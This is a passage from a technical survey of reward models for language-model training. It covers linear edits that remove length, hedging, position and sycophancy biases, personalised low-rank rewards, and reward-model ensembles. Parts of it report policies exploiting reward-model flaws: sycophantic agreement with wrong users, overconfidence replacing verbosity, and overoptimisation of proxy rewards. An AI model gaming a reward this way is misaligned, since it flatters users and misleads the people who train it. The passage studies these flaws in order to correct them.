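| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model seemed good at recognising long correct answers, but it was responding only to their length. With the length direction removed, it did no better than chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a long correct answer below a shorter wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Removing the length direction corrects both biases because it sets w·p to zero, whatever its sign.

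The two Qwen3 models share a training procedure but differ in size. Padding a correct answer lowered accuracy by 11.8 points for the smaller model and 13.9 points for the larger one, so the larger model was no less sensitive to length despite being 13 times the size. In *WorldPM*, larger reward models relied less on length, but the votes they were trained on favoured long answers. Data curation seems to have mattered more than size in the Skywork models.

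### Hedging, confidence and position

The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Using four sets of questions with known answers, Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On average, a correct answer beat a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often when it was hedged. The penalty ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the projection, it was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for all five models.

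The edited models still distinguished direct answers from hedged ones. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it didn't. After the edit, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The embedding therefore already held information about whether the answer seemed right, but the head's general preference for directness had outweighed it.

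However, a full projection can remove too much. In another test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the whole confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen3 model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. With α = 0.5, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. In a reward model that already makes good use of stated confidence, the same direction contains both the bias and the useful signal.

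The projection reduced position bias less consistently. The researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. On the GSM8K questions, the projection cut this deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model, but it stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork's Llama model. Across the multiple-choice tests, the projection significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models.

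### Side effects

The edits had little effect on overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% after edits for length, position and hedging together. Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell by no more than 5 points, but this is a loose limit, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest drop among the newer models was AllenAI's, from 79.8% to 77.9% after the length edit.

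Accuracy can stay similar while the size of the scores changes a lot. In one Skywork model, the hedging edit shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. If every gap shrank in this proportion, the ideal policy would change as if the KL penalty were about four times as strong.

The length edit also reduced length bias in best-of-N selection. With 64 candidate answers to each GSM8K question, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The accuracy of the four newer models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Their length bias was easy to measure in constructed pairs but had little effect on which of these answers they selected.

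Whether a correction appears to work also depends on how the bias is measured. An earlier correction fits a smooth curve to length and reward across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, this cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Some prompts call for longer answers, and those answers also tend to score higher, so a correction fitted across prompts can miss the correlation within each one. The projection reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. It also raised the length-adjusted win rate above that of the unedited reward model for four of the five models, but the win rate for the fifth, AllenAI's, fell to 46%.

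### Agreement with the user, and familiar styles

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model had ranked correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured agreement with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then removed the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, the larger Qwen3 model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

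Agreeing with a user is often right, so removing all agreement also removes useful information. A more precise edit would need a direction that separates agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with a user who is right. The researchers looked for one using iterative projection. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of embeddings, removed the direction it found, and trained another. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

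| Property | AUC before removal, across five models | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style of a particular language model | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Hedging fits the idea of a single-direction bias very well, and length mostly does. In the smallest Skywork model, length was still partly readable after one direction was removed (AUC 0.77), which suggests that this network encodes length along several directions. Most models hardly had a usable direction for agreement in the first place, which explains why the edit could not separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement.

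"Style" here means how typical a response is of one language model compared with others. The researchers measured how likely each response was under ten language models and correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but some were much larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This need not be pure bias, because such text may also be better on average.

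Fein and colleagues class both style and sycophancy as too complex for a linear edit. The iterative test only weakly supports this for style, since removing one direction made style almost unreadable in four of the five models, much as it did for position. A stronger reason is that style is tied to a response's content and varies with the prompt, so one fixed correction would probably not suit every case.

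### Editing the head for subtler flaws

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied projection to flaws that are harder to spot than length. Two attorneys prepared questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as an unsupported authority or a missing caveat, at almost the same length. Adding 419 general pairs from an existing test brought the total to 1,203. Eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Size predicted performance poorly. The 20-billion-parameter model reached 79.9%, compared with 82.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

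For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four kinds of flaw it handled worst. For each kind, they took the training pairs in which the flawed answer had scored higher and averaged the differences in embedding between the flawed and the good answer. This gave a direction v for each flaw. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the edited head is

w′ = w − αPw, so that w′·v = (1 − α)(w·v).

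At α = 1, the flawed and good answers in those training pairs have the same average score. Above 1, the good answers score higher on average, which is presumably why the best values of α were between 1.10 and 2.50.

Accuracy on the chosen flaws rose for every model, by 15 to 36 points. The individual gains average 24.0 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. On the remaining flaws, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose by an average of 5.3 points, but half of that gain came from one model, and Liu and colleagues had also used RM-Bench when choosing α. Some losses don't show up in the averages. One 3-billion-parameter model improved from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

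The edit changed only w, so the embeddings must already have contained information that separates the good answers from the flawed ones. Correcting these mistakes didn't require a larger backbone, because they came partly from how the head weighted the embeddings.

### Nineteen named scores on one embedding

A reward model with separate heads for separate qualities might seem easier to correct. ArmoRM, built on Llama-3-8B, has 19 linear heads with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, which all take the same embedding as input. A small network combines their scores using weights that depend on the prompt. This differs from averaging an ensemble of reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. The combined score reached 90.8% on RewardBench in Duan and colleagues' comparison.

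An informal audit examined the 19 scores separately, using 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. It reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions and trained a linear probe for each score to predict whether a response scored above or below the median. Accuracy ranged from 0.74 for depth to 0.92 for engagement. Each score is by construction a linear function of the full embedding, so a linear probe should be able to recover it, and the result doesn't establish that the score named "safety" measures safety.

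The scores were also far from independent. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, the correlation between safety and honesty was 0.86, and 25 of the 171 pairs exceeded 0.7. Yet the heads' weight vectors were almost perpendicular. The two facts are compatible because the correlation depends on the embeddings as well as the weights:

Cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, so do the two scores. Some of this is to be expected, since helpful answers usually are correct.

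The audit also used pairs from HelpSteer2 in which people's ratings differed mainly on one quality. On 200 pairs that differed in verbosity, the verbosity score was higher for the more verbose response 95% of the time. On 200 pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety score was higher for it 71% of the time. The difference between those two scores could be chance, but the safety score clearly responds to more than safety. A developer who raised its weight to make a policy safer would also reward several other qualities.

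### Choosing edits by covariance

The same reasoning reveals a weakness of simple projection. Making w perpendicular to the direction of a feature does not make the scores uncorrelated with the feature. A later method by some of the researchers behind HARVE targets the correlation directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, train a sparse autoencoder with one coordinate z_a for each of several named attributes, including length, confidence and emoji use. It learns them from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that change one attribute. For each attribute they compute C_a, the covariance between the embedding and z_a, and edit the head:

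w_a = w − λ · (w·C_a)/(C_a·C_a) · C_a.

Since w·C_a is the covariance between the score and the attribute, setting λ = 1 makes that covariance zero on the data used to compute it. On three tests of bias, a single such edit raised accuracy by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. Edits along the autoencoder's own directions for the same attributes raised it by 0.6 points or less, so the direction that represents a feature is not always the best one to edit.

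BiasReducer also chooses which attributes to correct in each new dataset, without using preference labels. It ranks them by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. Combining several edits raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points across five reward models. The largest gain came on a test built from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, where average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The edits stopped style from lowering average accuracy below chance, but the models still chose the preferred response only about as often as guessing would.

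This way of choosing edits does not test whether the scores should depend on an attribute. If the users of a new dataset want longer answers, the scores may vary strongly with length for a good reason, and BiasReducer could select length for removal anyway. Its main safeguard is a limit on how much each edit may reduce accuracy on the original preference data, but the annotators of that data may have wanted something different from what the new users want.

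### Whether the policy responds

HARVE was tested only on reward models, but Liu and colleagues also trained policies with and without BiasReducer's edits. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral and trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' responses.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Mean words |
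|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

With the edited reward model, both policies wrote shorter responses of equal or better quality than with the original, and they were less sycophantic. In this case, changing only the head did change their behaviour.

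A correction can also have effects that no test of the targeted bias would detect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork's Llama reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest level shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change.

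They attribute this to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and this reward model already penalised hedged answers by 27 points in the earlier tests. Shorter responses may also leave less room to work out an answer, so overconfidence may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

In the runs without a penalty, the reward model had the same strong preference for direct answers, but the policy's stated confidence was no different after training. A bias that is large in constructed pairs may have little effect if the policy's own responses rarely differ in the biased feature, or if other features mostly determine their scores.

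Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. Their proof shows that changing only the base policy can turn a successful correction into a failed one, with the same reward model, correction and test set. This fits the covariance identity for the ideal policy, which depends on the base policy's responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the measurements needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing each correction with at least two base policies, by best-of-N or by training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

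## How many preference directions the data support

ArmoRM's developers chose its 19 qualities in advance. Other researchers have tried to find separate preferences in ordinary comparisons, which record the winning response but not the reason for it. A reward model with several directions could separate preferences that a single score averages together. But an extra direction helps only if the labels contain enough evidence to find it.

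### Components of pooled comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtained thousands of reward heads without training any of them. They ran a fixed backbone over about 550,000 comparisons and computed the difference between the two embeddings in each, z = φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻). They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to it, and so on. Each of these components serves as a separate reward head in a Decomposed Reward Model, so an embedding with 2,048 coordinates gives 2,048 heads.

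The components are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ]. Swapping the winner and the loser turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so Σ would be the same if every label had been assigned at random. The labels affect the components only if the average of z is subtracted first, as is usual in PCA, and subtracting it removes the average difference between winners and losers.

A direction of large variation may therefore be unrelated to what people prefer. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 10 units of length and 1 unit of correctness, and people always prefer the more correct response, which is longer in half the pairs. Then z is (10, 1) in half the pairs and (−10, 1) in the rest. The variation is 100 along length and 1 along correctness, so the first component is length, which predicts the labels no better than chance. Subtracting the average, (0, 1), reduces the variation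 along correctness to zero, which removes the only direction that predicts the labels.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that PCA is unsupervised and that the sign of a component is arbitrary. They also argue that a trained preference direction w should roughly match one of the components, but their derivation doesn't support this. For small t, they approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct, which leads to Σw = (2λ/c)w, where λ is the strength of a penalty on the size of w. Since c is −¼, the right-hand side is −8λw, and because Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. The argument assumes that z averages zero, in which case no linear head has a lower Bradley–Terry loss than one that scores every response zero. Finding out which of PCA's candidate directions matter requires labels.

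Some components predict specific preferences much better than a single reward head does. The researchers tested the 100 components with the most variation on RewardBench and on RPR, a test of preferences that depend on context. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model as the backbone, the best component for user-friendliness was right on 79.8% of pairs and the best for humour on 96.4%. A single head trained on the same comparisons scored 50.6% and 69.0%. Picking the best of 100 components on the test itself inflates their scores, but if 100 heads guessed at random on about 80 pairs, the best would score only about 64%.

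The first component, which was found without using the labels, had the best overall accuracy. It scored 73.5% on RewardBench, almost the same as the trained head's 73.3%. It probably did this well because the backbone was already a trained reward model, so its embeddings separated better responses from worse ones. The additional directions helped with particular criteria but hardly at all on average.

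### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, studied the reasons for people's choices instead of the embeddings. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4o suggest why each visitor preferred the winning answer. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different reasons and grouped them into 230 categories. Only 21 categories appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these covered more than 89% of the original reasons. Clarity came up in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

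Fifty human raters then reviewed 20 comparisons each. They saw which response had won and selected likely reasons from a list of five, or "other reason(s)". They selected "other" 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of human preferences. However, the raters were explaining strangers' choices, and a list of plausible reasons may discourage people from thinking of other reasons.

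There can be fewer preference directions than named categories. Thoroughness and conciseness are separate categories, but they could be opposite ends of one direction. Concepts with different names can also have almost the same direction in an embedding. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues measured the directions of 11 named concepts, including helpfulness, factuality and safety, in a reward model's embedding space. The 11 directions had an effective rank of only 3.48. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means identical directions.

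The categories also describe reasons for choices rather than differences between people. If everyone valued clarity, accuracy and conciseness in the same proportions, one set of weights on the 21 categories would describe the whole population. To find out whether the proportions differ, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person.

### Shared directions and personal weights

Low-rank personal rewards use this information. Each user's reward is

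r_u(x,y) = φ(x,y)·V w_u,

with K shared directions in V and the user's own weights in w_u. The approach resembles a recommender system that predicts one viewer's ratings from the patterns in everyone's.

Whether weights can be negative matters most when there is only one direction (K = 1). *LoRe* requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so in this case every user has a weight of 1 and the same reward. If the weights had to be non-negative but didn't have to sum to one, users could differ in how strong their preferences were, but no user could prefer the opposite of what another preferred.

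Suppose the single direction v measures length, and a long response scores 2 units higher on it than a short one. A user with a weight of 1 prefers the long response with probability σ(2) = 0.88. A user who likes short responses equally strongly should prefer the long one with probability 0.12, which requires a weight of −1. A weight of zero or more always gives the long response a probability of at least 0.5.

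A second column solves the problem because, if the columns are v and −v, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give −0.5v. Non-negative weights need only one more column than signed weights to cover the same range of rewards, so the restriction is severe at K = 1 but minor at K = 8. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with simulated users whose tastes conflicted. At K = 1, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, compared with 89.0% for a model with signed weights. At K = 2, LoRe reached 88.8%.

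Signed weights make the individual columns harder to interpret. For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves all the rewards unchanged, so only the combined directions V w_u have a fixed meaning. For example, columns for length and warmth could become columns for their sum and difference without changing any prediction.

### The reported gains

Bose, Xiong and colleagues built LoRe on frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They learned V from one group of users, then fitted only the weights for new users. One of their datasets was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers in live conversations. LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for one reward shared by everyone. It was as accurate for new users as for those in the training data, although the new users had supplied fewer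 than four comparisons each on average.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) later ran LoRe on the same three datasets and compared it with their own method, variational reward factorization (VRF). They ran LoRe with a different backbone, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained along with the rewards. The table shows pairwise accuracy in both studies. PersonalLLM contains simulated users, while TL;DR contains the Reddit summaries and human labels that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

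| Data and study | One shared reward | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues | 86.4% | 93.8% | – |
| PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 63.7% | 66.5% | – |
| TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

In the second study, LoRe's advantage disappeared on PRISM and reversed on PersonalLLM. VRF kept an advantage on all three datasets, though it was below 2 points on PRISM. VRF represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single point, and the distribution is wide when the user has given few or inconsistent labels. It derives the user's weights from the distance between this distribution and K shared distributions. Training gives less influence to comparisons on which the shared rewards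 disagree.

This caution about uncertain predictions seems to have been essential. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's accuracy. Comparing VRF with the shared-reward model doesn't show how much of VRF's gain comes from personal differences, because the shared-reward model used a different loss and had only one direction.

### Reward features and the number of raters

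Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed the same linear structure as LoRe but with signed weights and a backbone that learns together with the shared directions. They also analysed how much data such a model needs. Suppose m raters supply n labels each. For a given reward model and large m, the gap between its loss on these labels and its loss on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

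√(2g · (A/n + B) / m).

A is the average variance of the loss within one rater's labels, B is the variance of the average loss between raters, and g depends on the confidence required. Collecting more labels from each rater reduces only the term that contains A. For a fixed total of mn labels, the bound is proportional to √(A + nB), so it is smallest when every label comes from a different rater. If A and B are equal, ten labels from each of 1,000 raters give a bound 2.3 times as large as one label from each of 10,000.

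One label per person is not enough to estimate that person's weights, so Barreto and colleagues first learn the shared directions from many raters and then ask each new user for more labels.

One experiment used simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten labels from a new user, a model with 32 learned directions predicted about 70% of that user's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when the prompt contained the same ten labels.

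In another comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model without data on which rater supplied each label, then fitted a personal final layer for each new user. The personalised models were no more accurate than the unpersonalised one. When half of the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, representing adverbs in the backbone does little to help predict the pooled labels. Training on those labels can therefore weaken distinctions that the personal layers would need.

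Barreto and colleagues did not have labels from individual people, so they treated eight public reward models as users on one dataset and ten on another. They kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, which made personal differences easier to find than in ordinary data. Reward features matched or beat the alternatives in most of these tests.

### A re-test on real users

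To measure the contribution of the personal weights directly, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

User u's vector is w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is that user's departure from it. Both parts were fitted together with V, with separate penalties on the size of Vw̄ and of each Vδ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single shared reward, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contributed.

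The embeddings came from a frozen Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers sampled 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. Each user had at least 50 comparisons in English, with a median of 225. The researchers also used 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. They compared the results with the scores from Skywork's original head, which predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices in Community Alignment.

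On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition was 0.030 more accurate than the original head, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This gain was about the same at every K from 1 to 20. LoRe was 0.032 less accurate than the original head at K of 5 and above. Its accuracy was 0.995 on the training data but only 0.61 on the test data, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 0.725 on the training data and 0.67 on the test data.

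This is a clear case of overfitting. At K = 8, V alone has 32,768 weights (8 for each of the embedding's 4,096 coordinates), while the training data contained about 27,000 comparisons. At K = 1, LoRe was only 0.004 below the original head. The researchers attribute the difference between the methods to the penalties on reward size, which the published version of LoRe lacks.

The gain of 0.030 came entirely from the shared part. Setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019. Even at K = 1, signed weights allowed any user's fit to reverse the shared preference, but only 13 of 1,000 did. The result was the same after removing the penalty on the personal terms, and after restricting the test to the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted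 to someone else.

Personal weights didn't help new users either. The researchers learned V and w̄ from 140 people, then fitted δ_u for 60 others.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

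With five comparisons, the personal weights mostly fitted noise. More labels reduced the harm but never produced a gain.

One shared direction therefore captured everything these models could predict about new choices, but it was not unique. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each half separately, the two shared directions had a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores correlated at 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. ArmoRM's nearly perpendicular heads gave correlated scores for the same reason.

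### The bug in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy. They report, citing private correspondence with the LoRe researchers, that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published numbers. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected response. A reward model could then identify the rejected response by its punctuation in both the training and test data.

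After the formatting was corrected, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the accuracy of the original head. The code had also mistakenly used a column from an internal layer instead of the reward head.

Other people can inspect the code but can't check the correspondence. The flaw's exact effect on the published results is still unclear, because the flawed code gave an accuracy of about 0.98, while the published figure for PRISM was 0.71. Lee and colleagues also found no advantage for LoRe on PRISM, but they used a different backbone, so their comparison was not a direct replication.

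### Could the method have missed personal preferences?

A method that finds no personal differences may be unable to detect them. The researchers therefore simulated data with known differences. Sixty simulated users judged the same 1,200 responses, and for 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. One shared direction predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, compared with 91.1% for each user's own direction. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was 0.40 higher with a user's own direction than with another user's. Even with these known differences, the method matched only about half of the users to the correct direction.

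They then added an artificial preference to PRISM. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed the existing preference along it, and split the users into two groups with opposite preferences along it. With no added preference, accuracy was 0.54. When the added preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings, accuracy rose to 0.83, with 15 comparisons per user. PRISM therefore contains enough labels per person to reveal a personal preference of this strength.

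The test added a very strong preference signal, half the length of the embedding difference. If that difference were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, only 1/64 of its length would lie along any one of them, and the added signal would be 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but a personal taste for slightly warmer answers could still be far weaker than the added signal.

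Preferences could also take a form that the model can't express. Reward Basis Decomposition uses the same weights for a user on every prompt, so someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about history would look inconsistent. Training on pooled labels may also have removed some personal distinctions from the frozen Skywork backbone, as in Barreto's experiment. In PRISM, different people rarely judged the same pair of responses, which makes it hard to separate real disagreement from noise.

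The result shows that a developer can give every user a separate set of weights without learning anything about that user that helps predict new choices. It is specific to one backbone and two datasets, and it does not rule out the existence of individual preferences.

### Where other methods find gains

Several directions did help in some 2026 studies, usually when personal differences were strong or the model had more information about the user. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with several linear heads and a router, a small network that sets each head's weight for each prompt. With ordinary training, the router gave all the heads almost equal weight, so together they acted like a single linear head.

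The researchers then added three penalties. Two trained the router to favour a few heads on each prompt but use all the heads across prompts, and the third discouraged the heads from giving similar scores. In a test with five heads, the average correlation between them fell from 0.59 to 0.01. The heads also began to specialise in topics such as cooking or fiction.

Adjusting the router using 50 examples of a new preference from RPR raised accuracy by 25.8 points with the penalties and 9.6 points without them. Both models had the same number of heads and the same data, so the model without penalties could use fewer directions than its number of heads suggested. However, the penalties reduced overall accuracy on the test with five heads from 72.9% to 70.2%. RPR defines its preferences by category, such as humour or scientific rigour, which probably makes them more consistent than a real user's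 tastes.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding user profiles also improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area with Llama-3.1-8B, by up to 7.4 points. In the benchmark's test of downstream performance, a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family (0.219 against 0.179), so a larger model did not by itself improve personalisation.

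### Better predictions and different responses

Most of these results are about predicting which of two existing responses a person preferred. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition were tested only this way. A few studies also tested whether personal rewards lead to different responses.

Barreto and colleagues used best-of-N selection with up to 40 responses to each prompt. Simulated users preferred the response chosen with their own weights more often than the one chosen by a shared reward, and this advantage grew with N. Lee and colleagues report that VRF had the highest best-of-N win rates among the methods they tested on new PRISM users.

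*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised responses on real people. The researchers used signed weights and learned the shared directions from simulated users. Each of 28 volunteers then compared 15 pairs of responses, and the researchers estimated the volunteer's weights from these comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

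This is good evidence that the reward improved the output, but weaker evidence for personal weights, because responses selected with the volunteers' average weights might also have beaten the default. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the number of directions on PRISM and found little improvement beyond six when each user supplied 40 labels. To get several labels for each pair of responses, they had added labels from language models simulating users. Six is therefore an estimate of how many directions are useful for partly simulated preferences. In the re-test, which used the original labels, using more than one direction did not help.

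Instead of asking users to compare responses, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, generated 64 responses to each prompt and measured how closely the words of each one matched a text the user had written. The best of the 64 was usually much closer than an average response. The reward models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters and could read information about the user in the prompt, captured at most 23% of the possible improvement.

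A small network with about 3 million parameters did better on all nine datasets. It used the generator's hidden states for the prompt, the user's profile and the response, and learned from the same measure of word overlap. Ma and colleagues report that it also matched personalised reward models fitted to labelled comparisons. However, its evidence was text written by the user, which contains much more detail than a choice between two responses. Word overlap may also reward the right facts as much as the right style.

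These methods selected or guided responses without changing the language model's parameters, so they show that personal rewards can affect what a user receives, but not how a policy would change if it were trained on them. A useful next experiment would have real users blindly compare a response selected with the shared direction to one selected with their own. If the two selections were usually the same, or users had no preference, the personal weights would add little or nothing for those users.

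## Averaging several reward models

LoRe and its successors fit different reward functions because users differ. Developers also train several reward models that are meant to measure the same thing, and average their scores. The benefit of averaging depends on how much the models' errors differ.

### Five proxies and three ways to combine them

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. For each ensemble, they trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the labels to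 imitate disagreement between human labellers.

They tried three ways of combining the five scores:

mean: R = (1/J) · Σ r_j

worst case: R = min r_j

variance-penalised: R = mean − λ · variance

Suppose one of J = 5 reward models gives a response 3 points and the other four give it 1. The mean is 1.4, the worst case is 1, and the variance-penalised score at λ = 0.5 is 1.08. A second response that every model scores at 1.2 ranks below the first under the mean but above it under both cautious rules.

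In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies had final gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With noisy labels the gain was about 75%, though the paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest gain. These percentages are hard to compare with gains in other experiments because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

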